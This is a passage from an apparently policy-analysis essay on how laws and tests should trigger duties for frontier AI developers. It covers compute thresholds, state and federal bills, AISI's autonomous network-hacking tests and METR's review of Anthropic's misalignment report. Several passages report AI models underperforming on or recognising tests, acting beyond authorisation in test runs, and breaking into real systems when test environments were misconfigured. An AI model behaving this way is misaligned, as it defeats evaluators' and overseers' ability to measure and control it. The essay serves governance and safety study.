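The voluntary Code of Practice comes closer. Companies that sign it commit to defining levels of risk for their models, at least partly in terms of capabilities, and deciding in advance which levels they will accept. They must do this for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the risk from a model is unacceptable, they commit to reducing it before they go on. The company still chooses the levels, but it has to explain them to the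 Commission's AI Office.

The Commission has had the power to inspect AI models since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%" (August 2026). Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and it can demand access to the source code. Under Article 93 it can tell a provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. The Commission doesn't need to prove that anyone intended or foresaw the ability, but it does need a reason to look at that model, and it usually needs the company's own documents to find one.

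### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to. The main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists these duties as publishing a safety framework and a report on each new model, and sending summaries of internal risk assessments to the state.

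SB 53 sets a level of harm but lets developers set the capability thresholds. It defines the harm in terms of "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

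This makes a company's promise legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer whose model reached its hacking threshold could raise the threshold, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that did this the week before a release would look terrible, and fear of that may restrain companies more than anything else in the law.

In the findings of ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators refer to advanced capabilities that "emerge" in frontier models. They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

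New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators later agreed to replace the cost test with California's test of $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. This power could matter more than the act's wording, because the department may be able to specify what a framework has to contain.

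Illinois has enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them bans releasing a model because it reached a stated level of ability.

### Why laws count operations

A developer can't test a model until it has trained at least part of it, but it has to plan how much computation to use before it books the chips. Inspectors can check that amount against cloud bills and hardware records, and, unlike a test result, it doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Legislators therefore use computation to decide which developers must test their models, and then use the results to decide what else those developers must do.

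The arithmetic is simple. To process one token of training text, a model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights. Engineers therefore multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens. If the coding model has 500 billion parameters and the company trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is:

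6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations uses nine times the EU's threshold and 10% less than California's. EU law therefore presumes that it poses systemic risk, but California's SB 53 doesn't classify it as a frontier model. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a little over 10^25 further operations of post-training would bring the model under the law. Its developer would certainly know this and might limit the total to 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay below the threshold.

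*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a rough threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The same figure appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold for a risky subject is sensible, but it would be hard to apply to hacking, because the relevant data is ordinary code, which nearly every general model is trained on.

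### Models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided the best evidence on how well a threshold of 10^26 operations now captures frontier models. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computation used to train them have typically been too high.

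If he is right, SB 53's duty to report on each new frontier model has covered fewer models than outsiders probably assumed. Anthropic publishes long accounts of its models anyway, but a more secretive company with an equally strong model would not have to. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a company can use it on thousands of experiments and then train the final model with relatively little, and the thresholds mostly count the computation used to train the final model.

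Efficiency gains widen the gap each year. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, training a model as good as the coding model would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.5 × 10^24 after two, dropping below the EU's line after about 15 months. The estimate is an average over many tests and could be far off for hacking in particular, but even a threefold yearly gain would bring such a model under the line in two years.

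Whether a legislature should then lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to keep covering models at one fixed level of danger, such as the ability to capture a defended network, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models in the world may have to rise as developers buy more chips. The Commission can amend the EU's figure in either direction, but lowering it to 2.5 × 10^24 operations would extend the duties to many more companies, most of which have no dangerous models.

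Training thresholds also don't count the computing power that customers use later. A model may find more flaws if a customer lets it reason for longer or runs a thousand copies at once, but this extra computation doesn't add to the developer's total.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate developers according to their size, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative threshold. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its model weights and what it does with models it hasn't released. A law that regulates one model at a time can easily miss this. Governments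 similarly supervise banks as a whole, not only their individual loans.

This approach deals well with Kaplan's point. A very large developer would have duties for all its models, including an efficient one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those duties would apply before anyone discovered a dangerous ability, and the developer could not avoid them by trimming a training run.

A trigger based on a developer's size can miss small developers with dangerous models. Suppose the coding company earns $800 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. Its yearly AI spending of about $670 million is below the paper's example threshold, even though its model can break into defended networks. A firm that downloads a strong model and trains it further on break-ins might spend less than a million dollars. Size works as a trigger only while dangerous abilities are expensive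 to develop, and the same efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds make those abilities cheaper.

American legislators have combined the two triggers in a way that keeps the weaknesses of both. Under SB 53, the main duties apply only if the company is large *and* the model exceeds 10^26 operations, so they don't cover a large company's efficient model below that threshold or a small company's model above it. Requiring only one of the two conditions would cover both cases, but legislators would then have to exempt large companies' trivial models, perhaps with a much lower compute threshold.

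### The American testing proposals

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Most proposals would have someone test powerful models, but they differ on who can act on the results.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the department's programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would have to use techniques at least as strong as those real attackers are likely to use.

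Under the bill, the department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend precautions, but the developer could then release the model whatever the report contained. The sponsors meant the programme to gather evidence for a permanent system, which the department would have to propose to Congress within 360 days. This plan was a reasonable first step in September 2025, but it looks slow after the cyber results of 2026.

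The main federal bill is now the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, its threshold is 10^26 operations. It sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, and must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

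The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, defines that level as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk. A model with large benefits can therefore pass while still posing a substantial risk. Suppose a coding model saves its customers $5 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the benefits are 50 times as large and the model passes with no further safeguards. A licensing rule would do better to require the verifier to ask whether the company can cheaply cut the 1% to 0.1%.

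The bill is stronger on emergencies. If a verifier finds a present or impending catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with new findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer need not be at fault to receive an order, and it would face heavy penalties only for disobeying one.

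The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce official to review its thresholds every two years and take account of gains in efficiency. Oddly, the official may only raise them. That would help if the 10^26 threshold came to cover too many harmless models, but it wouldn't help with the problem Kaplan described, where strong models already fall below the threshold. The emergency power doesn't cover those models either. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

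### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's proposals

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to show that the risk involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and that it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

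The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures, so the two proposals differ mainly in when the government can stop a model. Under FRONTIER the Secretary can stop it first and defend the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft it stays available until a judge rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and Stanciuc reports that it would bar every other agency from suspending a model. This complaint applies partly to both bills, because FRONTIER also makes its own procedure the only federal route for an imminent catastrophic risk, but it is more serious for Anthropic's draft because that procedure is slower.

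Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also objected that the draft has no licensing. He expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, which seems likely because developers choose and pay the evaluator.

Anthropic told legislators that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out things the company would like in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company may circulate less than its ideal bill, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a starting point.

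Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than his company's draft contained. In June he wrote that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

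| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Nobody, if the developer takes part | That the developer did not take part |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A federal court | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes |
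| Amodei, November 2026 | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | The government | That the training or the model is too risky |

A power to block training would apply to the coding model earlier than anything else in the table except FRONTIER's orders, which also cover development. It would also be the hardest power to use well, because the model would be unfinished and officials would have to rely on snapshots, forecasts and the record of earlier models.

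All these plans assume that good tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. That is a good reason to pay for better tests and to write laws that can adopt them, but not to wait, since laboratories already run tests that can show that a model can take over a network.

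### The coding model under each trigger

The table assumes that the coding company has never trained a larger model and wants to sell this one in both Europe and the United States.

| Rule | Status | Model at 9 × 10^25 operations | Model just over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Must test it and reduce the risks; the Commission can restrict it | The same |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No duties | Must publish and follow its own framework |
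| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No duties | Much the same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No duties | Framework and yearly audit; Commerce can suspend the model |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | No duties | Government tests, then free to release |

Ten per cent more computation would change four of the five rows, but would barely change the damage the model could do to a hospital's network. The test report is the best evidence of danger, yet it changes none of the entries in the third column. It is strong evidence for the Commission in the EU, but no US regulator would be entitled to see it under these rules.

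If the model was trained with just over 10^26 operations, the report matters, but less than one might expect. SB 53 requires the company to compare the result with the thresholds it has set for itself. The FRONTIER Act classes the company as large but not very large, so it must report catastrophic risks itself but has no licensed verifier with a duty to warn Commerce within 72 hours.

An emergency order would also require a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Capturing one company's network doesn't show that risk, but an attack that spreads could do that much damage. American officials put the damage from the NotPetya malware of 2017 at about $10 billion. Commerce would have to argue that a model able to take over one defended network could help somebody launch a similar attack. It would also have to argue that the danger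 was present or impending while the weights were still on the company's servers, which I expect would be difficult until the company set a release date.

A company threshold like OpenAI's would apply at either size because it depends only on the test result. It is the most precise rule for this model and the only one the company can rewrite.

### An ability on no list

Nearly every list includes hacking, but an ability that nobody listed is harder to regulate. Suppose the coding company's testers notice that the model is extraordinarily good at moving share prices with large numbers of small, lawful-looking trades. Nobody trained it to do that, and a criminal or a hostile government could use it to cause a crash.

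Company thresholds for hacking, biology and automated research would not apply, and the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't either. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks, violence, extortion and theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Lawful-looking trades directed by a person don't fit that definition well. The bill also excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage, so a crash that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value might not count as damage.

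The Risk Evaluation Act is broader. Its tests would look for loss-of-control scenarios, which include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". An ability can therefore matter because nobody meant the model to use it. But the phrase describes what a system does, and a model that trades only when a customer tells it to may never go beyond the scope anyone intended. The wording could also cover harmless behavior, such as a parking-information chatbot writing a poem.

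The EU's definition of systemic risk probably handles the case best. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers high-impact capabilities that significantly affect the EU market because of their reach or foreseeable harm. The full text includes harm to "society as a whole", so a financial crash easily fits. Signatories to the Code of Practice must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and their testing must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

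The coding company can test whether its model reaches "three captures in ten attempts", but under a broadly worded rule it can't know in advance whether an unnamed ability is dangerous enough to count. A catch-all therefore suits a duty to stop and report better than a fine or a ban. A law could require a developer that finds an unlisted ability of comparable danger to tell the regulator within a few days and hold the release until the regulator has set a level for it. The regulator would have a deadline, to prevent indefinite delay. The company could still miss the ability, because its testers would have been looking for something else.

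## Whether tests find abilities nobody was looking for

If the coding company's model captures the replica network even once, the company knows that the model can do it. Testers have to check that the model didn't exploit a mistake in the set-up, but they can usually settle that by reading the logs. The company learns much less from ten failures. The model may lack the skill, but the testers may also have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early, and the logs don't show what the model would have done with a better prompt. If nobody has thought of an ability, the company has no test results for it to interpret.

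### How testers bring out an ability

A tester who asks a chatbot to break into a network will probably get a refusal or, at best, a description of an attack. A score doesn't distinguish refusal from inability, so elicitation usually starts by switching off the model's safeguards. The model then needs a terminal to run commands and somewhere to keep notes, because a long attack produces more text than the model can process at once. After that, the tester can give it more time, let it retry, rewrite the instructions after seeing where it went wrong, and train it on examples of successful attacks.

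Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues measured how much this effort can add in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They gave a freely available coding model a set of hacking exercises, then tried repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts and training on the model's own successes. With eight hours on one high-end chip, which costs a few tens of dollars to rent, they raised the model's score by more than 40% of its starting value. A gain of that size would take a model from solving half the exercises in an ordinary test to solving at least 70%.

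A developer can also change the model after a test. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model captured the institute's 32-step network in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* noted that more computing during the test might have improved the result. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck could easily explain that difference, but the newer version also got through a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Both versions had the same name, so a certificate issued to "Claude Mythos Preview" after the first test would soon have been out of date.

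The Decoder reports that AISI warned its tests may slightly underestimate models with downloadable weights, because it had not tuned the tests for them. People who use those models have the most freedom to tune the models themselves, and they can also afford more attempts. A long run on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

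At a minimum, testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people most likely to misuse it. This is hard when the weights are published, because users can keep improving their methods for years. Models can also recognise some tests or underperform on them, which makes a low score even weaker evidence that an ability is absent.

### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose the test team runs the coding model 100 times and it never gets into the network. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. At a true success rate of 1%, that chance is 37%, so the team could easily see no successes. At 3%, it is just under 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3%.

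The true rate may be zero. But if it is 3% and customers make a million attempts, about 30,000 will succeed.

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate, at 95% confidence | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

For longer runs of failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. To be confident that the success rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million failures in a row.

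Even these figures overstate how well the tests work, because they assume that customers' attempts resemble the testers'. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise success rate for that prompt but little information about how often a better prompt would succeed. The company would usually learn more from trying 100 different approaches than from repeating one 1,000 times.

### The December 2026 network test

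AISI's earlier simulated networks each contained a weak route that the designers had left for models to find. The designers left no such route in its newest network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to see whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves. The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote afterwards that he had expected the network to hold for much longer.

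AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that both Astra models captured the network without human help, but that Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

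An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the same arithmetic as before, twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the conditions of the test.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways those conditions helped the models. Switching off OpenAI's safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, but it means an ordinary customer could not expect the same result. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. The models had no internet access.

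The models had no login details, but the extra access from the set-up error meant they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The security firm Irregular had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both can be right. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 52% for evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI's network had no defenders to evade, so a company with a good security team has some reason for hope.

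Irregular's short exercises gave little sign of the difference AISI found. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the models, yet one model captured Zero Energy every time and the other never did.

### Testing once per generation

Suppose a law required one test for each generation of models, with a warning level at one success in ten and the main threshold at three in ten. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, would have fallen below both levels and GPT-6 Astra would have passed both, so OpenAI would have had no time between the levels to prepare safeguards. Some of the gap between the models may come from size, because OpenAI now uses the name Sol for a cheaper line of models. But a warning level is useless if a company's models can pass both levels between one test and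 the next.

Sol's result also gave little reason for reassurance. Thesis9 reports that AISI said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and that it described its results overall as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Building tests also takes time. If AISI had started work on Zero Energy when Sol came out in July, it would have finished in December, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Regulators therefore need to commission tests of abilities that current models don't have, and accept that some of those tests will turn out too easy.

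### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also rely on negative results when they argue that a model is safe. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models as of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, roughly a model pursuing aims its developer doesn't want. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly with scale.

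In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

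Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their agreement is therefore reassuring only for now, because if a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the argument has to be made again for every stronger model, with the same methods that the reviewers distrusted. On a different risk, the automation of AI research, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,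 METR thought that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

### Looking for abilities that nobody has listed

AISI could build Zero Energy because people already worried about hacking. A test on a simulated company network would not reveal that a model was extraordinarily good at moving share prices.

The simplest way to find such an ability is to let people with very different jobs use the model with its safeguards off and ask what surprises them. In an afternoon, a trader might notice an ability that a security team would never think to test. The company can also compare the new model with its predecessor on a wide range of tests and investigate any unusual jump. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic. Even a set that large can only reveal abilities that help on at least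 one of the benchmarks.

Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune automated the search for unexpected abilities in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). One model invents tasks for another, including instructions and a way to score the answers. The program discards tasks too similar to earlier ones, and the first model uses the results to choose the next tasks. In tests on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, this produced thousands of tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of broader abilities and weaknesses. People who checked a sample of the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

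Later in 2025, Arash Afkanpour and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They had a model divide a subject into separate skills and write tasks for each, which produced more than 400 skills in mathematics. To save effort, they tested only some of these and estimated performance on the rest from results on similar skills. This works well for covering a known subject, but estimates based on similar skills would miss an isolated, unexpected ability.

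Automated searches have other limits. The model that invents the tasks may overlook the same abilities its makers did, and it will favour tasks that it can score quickly. It could prompt another model to explain a trading strategy, but testing whether the strategy would cause a crash requires a realistic market. Someone also has to read thousands of results and decide which abilities are dangerous.

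Testers can at least estimate how incomplete their search is, using a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. Ecologists now use it to estimate how many species they have missed. The chance that the next observation is new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose the coding company tries 5,000 varied tasks, each of which reveals one ability, and 100 abilities turn up only once. The next task then has about a 2% chance of revealing something new, so the company should keep looking. The estimate applies only to more tasks of the same general kind, and customers will try other kinds.

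Testers may also find behaviour they were not looking for. AISI was comparing two of its test networks, using seven models and 122 runs, when it discovered that agents had acted in ways it had not authorised. The behaviour was a tendency rather than a new skill, but AISI would have missed either if it had recorded only the final scores.

### Watching models after release

Customers find abilities that testers miss, so a developer can learn a lot from how customers use a model. In *Clio* (2024), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a system that groups conversations by subject and summarises each group, so analysts can spot unexpected kinds of use without reading individual chats. For example, an analyst could notice a new group of conversations about unusual trading patterns even though nobody had set the system up to look for one.

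Searching records thoroughly is difficult, even when a company knows what it is looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic found that one in August, about seven months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

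That search had a clear target. An unlisted ability has no equivalent of a web address to search for.

### When to test, and who should do it

A model can gain dangerous abilities during training, so a developer that waits until release to test for them leaves its own staff and systems exposed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. A developer could test for dangerous abilities at the same point. It should test again before release and after any substantial change, including a new version under the same name or a new set of tools.

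Testing at regular intervals also makes sense, whatever the company's release schedule. METR (2026) wrote in a June progress report that periodic assessment of a whole company looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. The argument also applies to unintended abilities, because a company may use a strong model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

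Developers are best placed to run most of these tests because they have the weights, the training records and the staff, but they benefit from a low score. Outside evaluators don't have that incentive, though they often have much less to work with. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. METR later received far more data for a study of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Even then, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations.

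In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's critical reviews suggest that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but Gyges is right that it lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot remove.

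A sensible law would have the developer test every important snapshot of a model and report the results. A government institute or licensed evaluator would repeat the most important tests and add some that the developer had not seen. These outside testers would need a version of the model without safeguards, permission to train it further and enough time to do so.

They would also need secure test environments. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. CyberScoop describes a similar mistake by Irregular on 29 July, when OpenAI's models exploited a real website they mistook for part of the exercise. Laws that require companies to test hacking ability with the safeguards off should also set standards for containing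 the tests.

### Whether the tests are good enough for legal duties

The case against relying on these tests is strong. Two companies with equally dangerous models may get different results because one has better testers, and the company that puts less effort into testing may end up with fewer duties. A new prompting method can invalidate a month-old result. A model could also pass every required test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

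Regulators in other fields also depend on imperfect tests, and they add safety margins. American aviation rules generally require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Margins can also protect the accused. The drink-driving limit in England is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but police normally don't charge drivers below 40, to allow for measurement error. An AI law could use both kinds of margin, requiring safeguards when a model comes near the threshold but imposing penalties only when there is clear evidence that the model has crossed it.

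Choosing the margin is difficult because hacking ability has no unit of measurement, whereas an engineer can calculate 150% of a load. A 50% margin would not have covered the jump from two Firefox attacks with Claude Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview.

Regulators can still allow for the two main sources of error, luck and weak elicitation. To allow for luck, they can use the highest success rate compatible with the results instead of the observed rate. To show a rate below 1%, a company would need 299 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $50,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. To allow for weak elicitation, regulators can assume that somebody else will get better results from the model than the company did. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and the company measures 40%, a gain like the one Wei and colleagues found would raise it to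 56%, so the company should already have safeguards in place.

Drug regulation is the closest comparison, because it deals openly with harms too rare for a trial to find. International guidelines expect companies to test a medicine for long-term use on about 1,500 people. If none of them has a particular side effect, it could still affect about one patient in 500. Regulators approve the drug anyway, monitor it and withdraw it if necessary. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also monitor and withdraw it, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall them, so it should have to meet a stricter standard before release.

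The tests are therefore good enough for regulators to impose duties, but not to remove them. One genuine success by a model should be enough to require safeguards. A run of failures should count in the company's favour only if the tests used the tools, prompts, computing power and number of attempts that the regulator specified, so that companies can't gain by testing badly.

A law can require a company to search competently for abilities that aren't on any list and to keep a record of the search. It would be unfair to fine the company for missing an ability that any competent search would have missed.

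## Rules triggered by harm

A rule triggered by harm can apply even when competent testers have missed a dangerous ability, because it depends on what happened to a victim. Suppose the coding company releases its model, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital has to cancel operations for two weeks. The hospital and its patients can then sue, even though the company never wanted the model to hack, but nobody has a claim before the harm occurs.

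Rules triggered by harm would mostly rely on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for a wrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law "America's current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI, and it almost certainly covers some harms without any new statute. Governments have started to use it too. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes claims for negligence and strict liability.

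### Negligence

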